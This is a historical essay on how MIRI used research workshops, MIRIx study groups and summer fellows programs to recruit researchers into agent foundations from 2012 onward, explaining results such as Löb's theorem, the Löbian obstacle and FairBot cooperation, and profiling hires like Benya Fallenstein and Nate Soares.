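# MIRI's research workshops, MIRIx study groups and summer fellows programs as routes into agent foundations research

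## MIRI, agent foundations and the shortage of researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk from AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. From 2013 it tried to build up a small theoretical field, now known as agent foundations, which asks how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world should believe, decide and trust. Hardly anyone worked on these questions, so MIRI invited mathematicians and computer scientists to research workshops, paid the expenses of local study groups called MIRIx, and ran summer fellows programs with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Listing the people who took part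 in these programs is fairly easy, but it is much harder to tell which of them would have found the field anyway. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

### The turn of 2013

Before 2013 MIRI mostly did outreach. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, recalled that the organization was just Yudkowsky until 2004, and that by 2006 most of its effort went into reaching the public. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that drew readers to the online forum LessWrong. MIRI's public research in those years consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky had made far more progress in private, a claim outsiders could hardly check.

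By the spring of 2013, MIRI had given up two of its three activities, with CFAR taking over the rationality training and Singularity University acquiring the Summit. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) explained why MIRI would devote most of its remaining effort to mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on strategy (how AI will develop, and what people can usefully do about it now) needed background knowledge that few people had and nobody had properly written down. But any mathematician with the right training could work on a well-defined mathematical problem, whether or not they cared about AI. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser reported with some excitement that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours. This is evidence that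 mathematicians would look at MIRI's results, but not much evidence that they would come and work on its problems.

Recruitment was part of the case for mathematics from the start. In a strategy conversation in October 2013, transcribed in MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted the most able people more easily than strategy did, and Yudkowsky said that he wanted to build a community of people who do research more than one of people who influence others. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, also questioned whether designers must build safety into a system from the ground up. Their doubt matters for recruitment because, if engineers can add most of the safety late, to systems they already understand in engineering terms, then MIRI was looking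 for the wrong people.

### The problems of agent foundations

MIRI first called its subject Friendly AI research. The agenda that defined agent foundations came out in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. A July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a new title for the agenda, so that readers would not confuse it with a second one on machine learning. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess to argue for developing theory first. Edgar Allan Poe thought no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon later described chess as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too big to search, but his description showed what a practical program should approximate. Soares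 and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory of intelligent agents in general. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but base their argument on the harm that mistakes could do.

Agents are harder to analyze than chess because an agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself. The best-known formal ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of those environments can contain it. Researchers are still trying to fix this. *Formalizing Embeddedness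 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits MIRI with one modified version of AIXI and describes direct work on the problem as seriously neglected.

One problem in agent foundations is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can assign probabilities to the chutes in the ordinary way. But a person who knows exactly how the machine is built may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The *AGI Safety Literature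 Review* (2018) gives the shorter example of betting on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. One in ten for each digit sounds right, but a theory has to explain why, and how the odds should change as the calculation proceeds. In an early attempt, Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable starting set of probabilities for logical sentences, but Sawin and Demski then proved that no computation can approximate it.

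Decision theory gets difficult once somebody can copy or predict the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Neither can affect the other, but they are bound to make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. Causal decision theory, which *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* describes as the dominant view among specialists, recommends the act with the best causal consequences. It holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, which leaves both programs worse off than if both had cooperated. One could object that if this program cooperated, its copy would too. Soares and Fallenstein question how to interpret that "if" when the other program runs the same algorithm in a different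 programming language, or behaves the same way only 98 percent of the time.

The "if" causes trouble even without an opponent. Demski and Garrabrant offer an agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows its own program well enough to know that it will not do A, then A has probability zero, and the usual formula for the chance of a result B given A breaks down:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0.

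An agent that decides by proof does no better. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five dollars if it can prove that the five brings more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it found a proof that "taking the five brings $5, and taking the ten brings $0", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic anything follows from a false premise. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a statement is provable if one can prove that it would be true if it were provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

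The remaining problem is how an agent can trust its successors. Soares and Fallenstein write that a programmer might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but could hardly do the same for an artificial general that runs a whole war and invents strategies as it goes. An agent that builds something smarter than itself is in the same position, because if it could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument for that trust, that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, leads to contradictions in formal logic. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

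### One researcher and a mailing list

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff. Yudkowsky was the only researcher, and the other four, including Muehlhauser, worked in operations. In April, MIRI's researchers had also included Carl Shulman, but he was due to spend nearly all of the year on strategy. Muehlhauser defended the four-to-one ratio by arguing that operations staff were easier to find and freed up the researcher's time. In its review of 2014, MIRI described the start of that year as a time when there were several open problems and "very few people available to do the work".

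The shortage reflected a lack of money and jobs as well as talent. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI said it might hire no mathematicians that year, partly because it lacked money and partly because small workshops, at about $5,000 each, were a cheaper way to learn who was productive. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), no other organization offered full-time jobs in this research.

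Some people, however, were already working on these problems without jobs in the field. In March 2010 MIRI held a decision theory workshop with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher, Anna Salamon and about a dozen others who came for part of the discussions. A mailing list grew out of it. By MIRI's account, that list produced much of the progress on newer decision theories over the next few years, mostly through Dai, Armstrong, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who were not on its staff. The work also took place on LessWrong. In 2009 Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent in effect does what it would have committed to before making any observations. Drescher contributed a problem in which the agent simulates its own predictor, and a method for turning puzzles about several agents into puzzles about one agent and a predictor. Dai took up the method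 in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*.

MIRI left most of this work out when it counted its output for 2000 to 2012. It regarded the research as something it had enabled, through the forum and the list, but had not really produced. That seems the right way to count, and the distinction also matters after 2012, because the new programs drew on the same pool of readers and correspondents.

### From reader to colleague

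MIRI called its recruitment process a funnel, running from prospecting through the development of prospects to hiring. It expected newcomers to start by reading the Sequences, MIRI's papers and, from March 2013, a page of recommended mathematics courses. From June 2013 they could apply for a workshop through a form. People who did well there might return, visit Berkeley for a few days or weeks to work on a problem, and eventually get a job offer.

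By June 2014 MIRI had found that newcomers struggled to contribute at research workshops because they needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. It decided to reserve the workshops mostly for people who had long followed the work, and to give newcomers tutorials, a written agenda and the study groups. In 2015 it also began paying productive MIRIx participants to do part-time research from wherever they lived. When recruiting conflicted with building a wider field, MIRI planned to favor recruiting.

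The study groups were deliberately informal. MIRI (2014) announced MIRIx at the end of May and said that a workshop could be as simple as friends reading papers together over snacks. The summer fellows programs were more intensive. The first, in July 2015, lasted three weeks. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) announced a two-week program to help new researchers contribute to MIRI's agenda, and *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited applicants to a fifth program in August 2019.

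| Program | Dates | Form | What MIRI wanted from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshops | From November 2012 | Three days to three weeks, mostly in Berkeley | Candidates for hire, wider knowledge of the open problems, new results |
| MIRIx | May 2014 until its discontinuation in 2024 | Local groups, from an evening's reading to several days of research | More people thinking about AI safety, names for workshop invitations, candidates for hire |
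| Summer fellows programs, with CFAR | July 2015 to August 2019 | Residential, two to three weeks, San Francisco Bay Area | Participants better able to do technical alignment research |

MIRI also planned to publish the Sequences as a book, because it had noticed that the people who contributed most had read them. The essays may have taught something useful for the research, or people who read a very long series of essays about reasoning may also tend to enjoy these problems. Either way, the essays had probably already won over many of the applicants, so a workshop should not get the credit for their interest.

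Here, "recruit" means someone whose first sustained contact with this research came through one of the programs. A recruit may have read the Sequences beforehand, but not already have worked on the problems. Slepnev came to Berkeley as a visiting researcher in 2014, but he is not a recruit because he had been contributing through the mailing list for years. Even a recruit might have entered the field another way a year later, and a workshop can also matter to a longtime contributor if it leads to a job.

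"Stayed" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that a person stayed on MIRI's staff, in agent foundations anywhere, or in AI alignment of any kind. Alex Altair was a MIRI researcher in April 2013 but was not among its full-time staff at the end of that year. Yet more than a decade later, Altair (2025) was arguing in *Agent foundations* about whether the field is mathematics or science.

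## The week-long research workshops of 2012 to 2014

MIRI held its first research workshop in November 2012 as a week-long experiment with four participants. Yudkowsky worked on probability and self-reference with Paul Christiano, of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Herreshoff had already worked with Yudkowsky on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009.

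The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a powerful formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". That week, the four showed that a system which assigns probabilities to sentences can come much closer to doing so. Roughly, it can describe its own probabilities to any degree of precision but not exactly, and this small vagueness avoids the contradiction. MIRI thought this was the first definition of truth expressive enough for reasoning about one's own reasoning. It also hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, though nobody had tried yet. Based on that one week, MIRI planned a series of workshops.

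### The series

The April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks. MIRI wanted to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute, so it brought together as many problems and people as it could. The original four returned, and eight others joined them for the first part: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Benya Fallenstein (whose first name MIRI then spelled Benja), Patrick LaVictoire from Wisconsin, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, and Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley. MIRI had planned the second part for only the original four, but by Muehlhauser's count five people stayed for all three weeks.

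These names come from the announcement because MIRI's *Research Workshops* page repeats the July participants under April, evidently by mistake. With the announced names for April, the 2013 lists contain 35 different people, which matches the total Muehlhauser gave. The "new" column below comes from comparing the same lists.

| Dates | People | New to the series | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
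| November 11–18, 2012 | 4 | 4 | Probabilistic reasoning about oneself | A definition of truth in probabilistic logic |
| April 3–24, 2013 | 12 | 8 | Several open problems at once | Robust cooperation; progress on truth and on the Löbian obstacle |
| July 8–14, 2013 | 8 | 3 | Logical uncertainty, the Löbian obstacle | A proof that one way of learning mathematics by induction goes wrong |
| September 7–13, 2013 | 11 | 8 | Decision theory | Better-posed problems; some progress on updateless decision theory |
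| November 23–29, 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | 6 | Logical uncertainty, self-reflective agents | Partial results that fed into December |
| December 14–20, 2013 | 13 | 6 | The same | Seven short technical reports |
| May 3–11, 2014 | 9 | 0 | Various problems | A technical report |

The July workshop made less progress per day than April's, and its main result was negative. Some mathematical statements have the form "every number has this property", where the property can be checked for any given number. A reasoner who has checked many numbers without finding an exception would naturally grow more confident in such a statement. The participants proved that if a system does this successfully, and becomes certain of every true statement of this form, its probability for some true statements one step more complicated can sink to zero. The twin prime conjecture, which holds that however far one counts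 there is always another pair of primes that differ by two, has this more complicated form. Abram Demski, whose earlier work on logical probability was one of the workshop's starting points, described the result in a blog post.

The September workshop had eight first-time attendees, though three of them, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev, had already been working on decision theory with MIRI's circle for years. The participants extended April's work on cooperation and made up new toy problems. One was a harder version of Newcomb's problem, in which a person must choose after a reliable predictor has acted on a guess about that choice. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop, the first outside Berkeley.

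By December, MIRI had noticed that results took far too long to reach people who had not attended. Participants therefore wrote up their work during the workshop and in the days after it. Fallenstein wrote three of the seven reports that MIRI released, and Yudkowsky, Nisan Stiennon, Jeremy Hahn and Nate Soares wrote one each. Hahn and Soares were at their first workshop, so a newcomer could evidently produce a short report within a week.

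One of the December problems, described in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, involves a property that, on the evidence, holds for exactly 90 percent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. A sensible reasoner with no other information would give an arbitrary number in that range a 90 percent chance of having the property. Demski's proposal, the best available until then, failed to give that answer.

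MIRI invited only veterans in May 2014. All of the original four were there, with Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares, Stiennon and Yuan.

### Who got in

MIRI chose the participants, but anyone could apply. Its notice for the July workshop named eight confirmed participants and said that people with a strong mathematics background could still apply. MIRI encouraged applications even from people who could not make the dates, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly. Only the eight named participants attended in July, so the late call for applications added nobody to that workshop.

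Between June and December 2013, 227 people sent serious applications. MIRI judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. It was still processing another 47 when Muehlhauser wrote his review. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before.

The participant lists from July to December contain exactly 23 people who had not attended before, the same as the number of successful applicants. This could be a coincidence. If it is not, everyone new applied through the form, including people like Dai whom MIRI would have invited anyway. The form was then partly a formality, and the figures may not represent a simple acceptance rate of one in ten. A better measure of the workshops' reach is therefore the half who were strangers, about a dozen people in seven months.

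Of the 35 participants in 2013, 15 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three participants were women, and three held faculty posts as assistant professors or above. Nearly all were under 30, and most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers. First-time participants gave a median score of 8.5 out of 10 for how happy they were to have come, but 21 of the 35 attended only one workshop that year.

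Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems. Seven visitors came for the first day only, including the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver, who gave a tutorial in December. Muehlhauser estimated that the tutorials introduced about 35 people, including the visitors, to problems they had not known well. The other participants, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein, already knew the problems.

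### Löb's theorem and the trusting successor

The Löbian obstacle, a topic at most of these workshops, comes from Löb's theorem. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and let □φ be the statement "S has a proof of φ". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the theorem as follows: if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

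The theorem implies that S can prove □φ → φ, the statement that if S proves φ then φ is true, only when S can also prove φ. Yet anyone who relies on S presumably believes this statement for every φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If S proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. If S can prove an implication and its premise, it can prove the conclusion, and S can prove this about itself. S can also prove that if something is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Then the following argument works within S.

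1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because a proof of L yields a proof of whatever L implies.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), because provability carries over implications.
4. □L → □□L, because what is provable is provably provable.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption □φ → φ.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L amounts to.
8. □L, because S has just proved L.
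9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6, but can't continue without it. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem also gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that could prove that it never proves 0 = 1 would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein explained how this applies to AI. The example is a toy AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be good. It considers replacing itself with a new version that has the same rule and goals. To justify the replacement, it would reason that the new version will act only when it has proved that the outcome is good, so the outcome will be good. But that inference requires □φ → φ, where φ is "the outcome is good". By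 Löb's theorem, the AI can prove this only for outcomes it can already prove to be good. It would therefore have to check all of the new version's actions in advance, which it cannot do if the new version is smarter.

The AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, PA+1 the same system with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 the system that adds the consistency of PA+1. An agent that uses PA+2 can prove the consistency of PA+1, the theory its successor uses. That successor can do the same for one that uses PA, and the chain ends there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the general pattern, in which each agent's theory has to be weaker than that of the agent that built it. This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to improve itself. One of Fallenstein's December reports described an infinite sequence of sound theories, each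 of which proves the next one consistent, so the chain need not end, although the theories still get weaker.

Weaver's tutorial covered another approach, from his paper *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He pointed out that it is easier to accept one particular judgment by another agent than to affirm in advance every judgment it might make. One could therefore forbid the second agent to act and use it only to prove theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this might mean limiting which parts of its own code it may change. That avoids the difficulty but gives up some of the freedom that made self-modification interesting.

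Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote the main paper on the obstacle. Bárász and Christiano helped refine it in November 2012, and Yudkowsky revised the draft heavily after April. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky said they had found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but had only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They had no satisfactory criterion for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic agent would.

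### Programs that read each other's code

The best-known result of the April workshop uses the same theorem to get two programs to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each can read the other's source code before it moves. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects even over differences in code that don't affect behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to a copy of such a program. The copy behaves as it did before, but the original will now defect against it.

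A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither program ever chooses a move.

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no proof that DefectBot, which always defects, will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it. For the same reason, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

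The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays another FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, since each would be right to cooperate if the other did, and neither would have found a proof of cooperation if both defected. To determine which happens, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

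1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements is a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

So Peano arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate, and each program finds the proof and cooperates. Mutual defection doesn't occur because each program looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

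FairBot still has a weakness, because it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Although this may sound like decency, Barasz and colleagues argue against it with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The cold virus could in principle mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly will not, so in a sense it "cooperates" unconditionally, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues think many things in the world that could be described as a CooperateBot are like the virus.

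They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it has to carry out the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that PA is consistent, which cannot be done in PA itself.

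The workshop built on earlier work by LaVictoire and by Slepnev, who had first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. The participants added a general theory of programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents. They showed how to calculate the outcome of any match between two such programs, and two of the authors wrote a program to check the results. They also looked for a best program in this class but found serious obstacles. For any two programs in the class that ever behave differently against another member, some third program rewards one and punishes the other.

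Barasz and colleagues were modest about applications. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, by Critch, who attended in April and July, took the obvious next step of limiting the computing power. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The project's influence has been small but respectable for something that came from a three-week workshop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) builds on this line of work, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still goes through FairBot's proof in an appendix.

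### Muehlhauser's verdict

In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser judged the workshops by the three aims he had set for them. They had found candidates for hire, and MIRI expected to take on two participants in the first half of 2014, who turned out to be Fallenstein and Soares. They had also made progress on the problems. He thought MIRI had published about as much technical progress in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined, but he didn't find this very surprising, since MIRI had never seriously tried before. The workshops had met the third aim, exposing more researchers to the problems, but those researchers did less independent work afterwards than he had hoped.

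He thought part of the trouble was that the participants were too junior. More experienced people would know related results, productive ways to work, and how to get a paper through peer review. Fallenstein later admitted, for example, that the July participants had been tripped up because they did not know Haim Gaifman's earlier work on logical uncertainty well enough, and called this avoidable.

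Muehlhauser was also torn about whom to invite. He could find earlier academic work on something similar to every problem Yudkowsky had described, which supported MIRI's hope that outsiders could contribute. But in his experience, most of the useful work came from people who thought about the problems as Friendly AI problems. Others could work all day on a problem that looked similar and produce nothing MIRI could use. If he was right, a workshop had to change what people cared about as well as teach them some mathematics, which would be hard to do in a week.

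MIRI's writing was another obstacle. When Muehlhauser talked to the top researchers he wanted, they most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort. In a January 2014 conversation (MIRI 2014), Steinhardt told him that differences in culture and communication were probably a bigger problem than any gap in background knowledge. Steinhardt suggested starting from software errors in autonomous systems, which people already worried about. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but some people had not been excited by it. MIRI also offered $20,000 to a philosopher with two prizewinning papers in decision theory to write up its results for other philosophers, but she found it too much work.

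Yudkowsky doubted that better descriptions would be enough. In October 2013, according to a summary by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei told him that academics only needed a problem explained in plain English, because they were trained to turn it into mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that he treasured people who could do this but would not count on them. He expected that MIRI would have to get a problem half or even 80 percent solved before it could hand it to anyone else. His view would help explain why a day or two of tutorials did not produce many independent researchers.

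### Did the problems matter?

Another possible reason few participants carried on is that they did not think the problems important. Steinhardt argued that the problems were not important in a long exchange under Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Muehlhauser had claimed that academics often leave easy theoretical results undiscovered for decades, and cited Christiano's work on truth as an example. He was puzzled that September's workshop had found so many easy results in decision theory, since many clever people already worked on it.

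Steinhardt's explanation was that new results were easy to find because MIRI had invented its own form of decision theory, which nobody else used. He compared this to his high school pastime of making up mathematical objects and studying their properties. He also said that people predict their own future behavior reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument that an AI would be different. He added that computer scientists routinely prove things about programs, and that the lack of a method that can settle such questions for all programs rarely gets in their way.

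Christiano, who replied first, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result. But he thought there was something real to understand, because no formal framework yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He also accepted that the work on cooperating programs was a toy problem where one should expect quick progress. He thought the work would not look out of place in theoretical computer science, apart from its unfashionable use of logic.

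As an example of proving things about programs, Steinhardt had proposed that an AI should accept a change to its own code only if the change came with a proof that it was safe. Fallenstein thought this missed the point and replied that MIRI had started from exactly this idea. Steinhardt trusted such an AI, she argued, because he believed that whatever it proved safe would be safe. The AI would need to reason the same way about its successor, and Löb's theorem blocks that step. Examining the successor's code line by line would not avoid the problem, because the first AI in a long chain cannot study the design of the millionth.

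This seems a good answer to the proposal, and it shows that the obstacle is more than a misunderstanding about undecidable problems. But the obstacle only matters in practice if an AI has to establish the safety of its successors by something like formal proof. In her interview with MIRI, Fallenstein argued that it would. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times and must have a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals throughout. A risk below one in 100 billion at each step would be enough. Steinhardt had suggested a statistical method that allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but Fallenstein thought most steps would still need extreme confidence, and formal proof was the only way she knew to get it. Running the new version many times and observing its behavior would not help, because nobody could simulate it as a superintelligence spread across the solar system.

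Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to Steinhardt in the October conversation, according to MIRI's transcript. He said he would trust what a thousand draws from a barrel implied about the next draw if the barrel's contents stayed the same. He did not trust tests on a weak system to show how a vastly stronger one would behave, because that would be like drawing from a different barrel.

When Fallenstein asked, Steinhardt confirmed his view that there is probably some form of reasoning, closer to the human kind, that Löb's theorem does not limit and that is still safe enough. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives this some support. It considers a hypothetical system that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments instead of proofs, and suggests that the system could plausibly trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, though nobody had a clear picture of how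 it would work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also questions whether proof would provide the confidence Fallenstein wanted, because an agent has to assume some probabilities about its environment before it can prove anything about it, and its proofs are then no more reliable than a statistical calculation. However, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle from Löb's theorem, so the problem is not limited to MIRI's toy AI.

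Steinhardt mainly complained that MIRI never gave a concrete example of the obstacle causing trouble. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, because she could not write down any realistic general AI. That was a fair excuse in 2013, but it also meant that nobody could show she was wrong.

Another commenter on the announcement of the tiling agents paper asked why this model deserved attention. He wrote that one could equally model a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that there might be ten billion other models just as plausible. He thought MIRI would do more good by spreading rationality and building a community. Yudkowsky answered that he would be glad to see a paper on a self-reproducing economy with stable values. He thought the first job was to propose any precise model,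 so that people could say exactly what was wrong with it. In material published in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, MIRI said it used logic because the machinery already existed and because logic was the simplest setting for studying reasoners with limited time to think.

For recruitment, the most telling thing about this dispute may be that Steinhardt started it, since MIRI had invited him to the April workshop and he was interested in its subject. He told Fallenstein that he spent much of his time as a graduate student on problems that could be described as versions of logical uncertainty. But he thought people should know the existing literature or have worked on concrete cases, and preferably both, before tackling such problems.

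## Two forum contributors who became staff: Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares

In March 2014, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI had hired two participants from the 2013 workshops, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as full-time researchers. He suggested that longtime followers mark the month as the one when MIRI started building its Friendly AI team. Both began in April, bringing MIRI from one full-time researcher to three. In its written announcement, MIRI told anyone else who wanted to join to apply for a research workshop, so the workshops in effect served as job interviews.

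### Fallenstein's results

Fallenstein posted technical work on LessWrong and attended four workshops before MIRI hired her. The announcement credited her with contributing to three results. The first was the work on programs that cooperate by means of Löb's theorem. The second, parametric polymorphism, was an approach to the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, the agent reasons in a theory that contains an unspecified whole number, and it trusts proofs made in the same theory with that number lowered by one. This lets the agent and its successor share a theory. The approach had its own problem, evident from the title of a December 2013 report, *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. The third result, "Fallenstein's monster", also concerned tiling agents, which are agents that can approve successors built like themselves.

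In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser counted parametric polymorphism among the main advances of the April workshop, which was Fallenstein's first. Within days of the December workshop, she posted a summary on LessWrong of its reports, three of which were her own. She referred beginners to an introduction by the mathematician John Baez.

MIRI had seen Fallenstein get results on problems it had only just set out, working in person with her future colleagues, and she was still getting results eight months later. An application listing her posts could not have shown this. She had also kept coming back, which most participants did not, so hiring her carried about as little risk as any hire MIRI could make.

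### The courses page

When Soares arrived in December, he had spent four months studying textbooks, most of them listed on MIRI's website, but had no results.

Louie Helm, then MIRI's deputy director, wrote the page, *Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers*, which went up in March 2013. *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a version for LessWrong, explains that people who asked what to study were told to learn mathematics and theoretical computer science, but didn't know whether that meant topology, linear algebra or ring theory. So Helm and some of MIRI's interns chose specific subjects and listed courses at four leading universities, with online courses for everyone else.

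By the end of the year, about a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the page. It also drew more unique page views than the site's donation page or its "About" page, even though those two were linked from everywhere on the site. MIRI thought the page had influenced many more people, since supporters said they routinely pointed clever young acquaintances to it, but Muehlhauser named only Soares as someone who got into a 2013 workshop through it.

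### Five hundred hours

Soares, born in 1989, had degrees in computer science and economics. In *On saving the world* (2014), he wrote that he had decided at fourteen to save the world, at first by working out a better system of government. He chose not to study mathematics because he thought he would need charisma, political connections and knowledge of how governments work. After three attempts at a startup, he worked as a software engineer at Google. In his spare time he was building a website about clear thinking, and while researching it he kept finding his points made better in LessWrong articles.

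Soares took what he called an embarrassingly long time to read the rest of the Sequences. When he did, he concluded that he had spent nearly a decade on the wrong problem. He then spent many months checking that he was not just seizing on the next big problem to come along, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. He began donating and feared that he would never be able to do more.

He studied from August 11 to December 12. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), he estimated the total at slightly under 500 hours, which is about twelve weeks of full-time work on top of his job. On weekdays he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. On weekend days he put in eight to twelve hours, on and off. He slowed down only in November, when he was also writing a novel.

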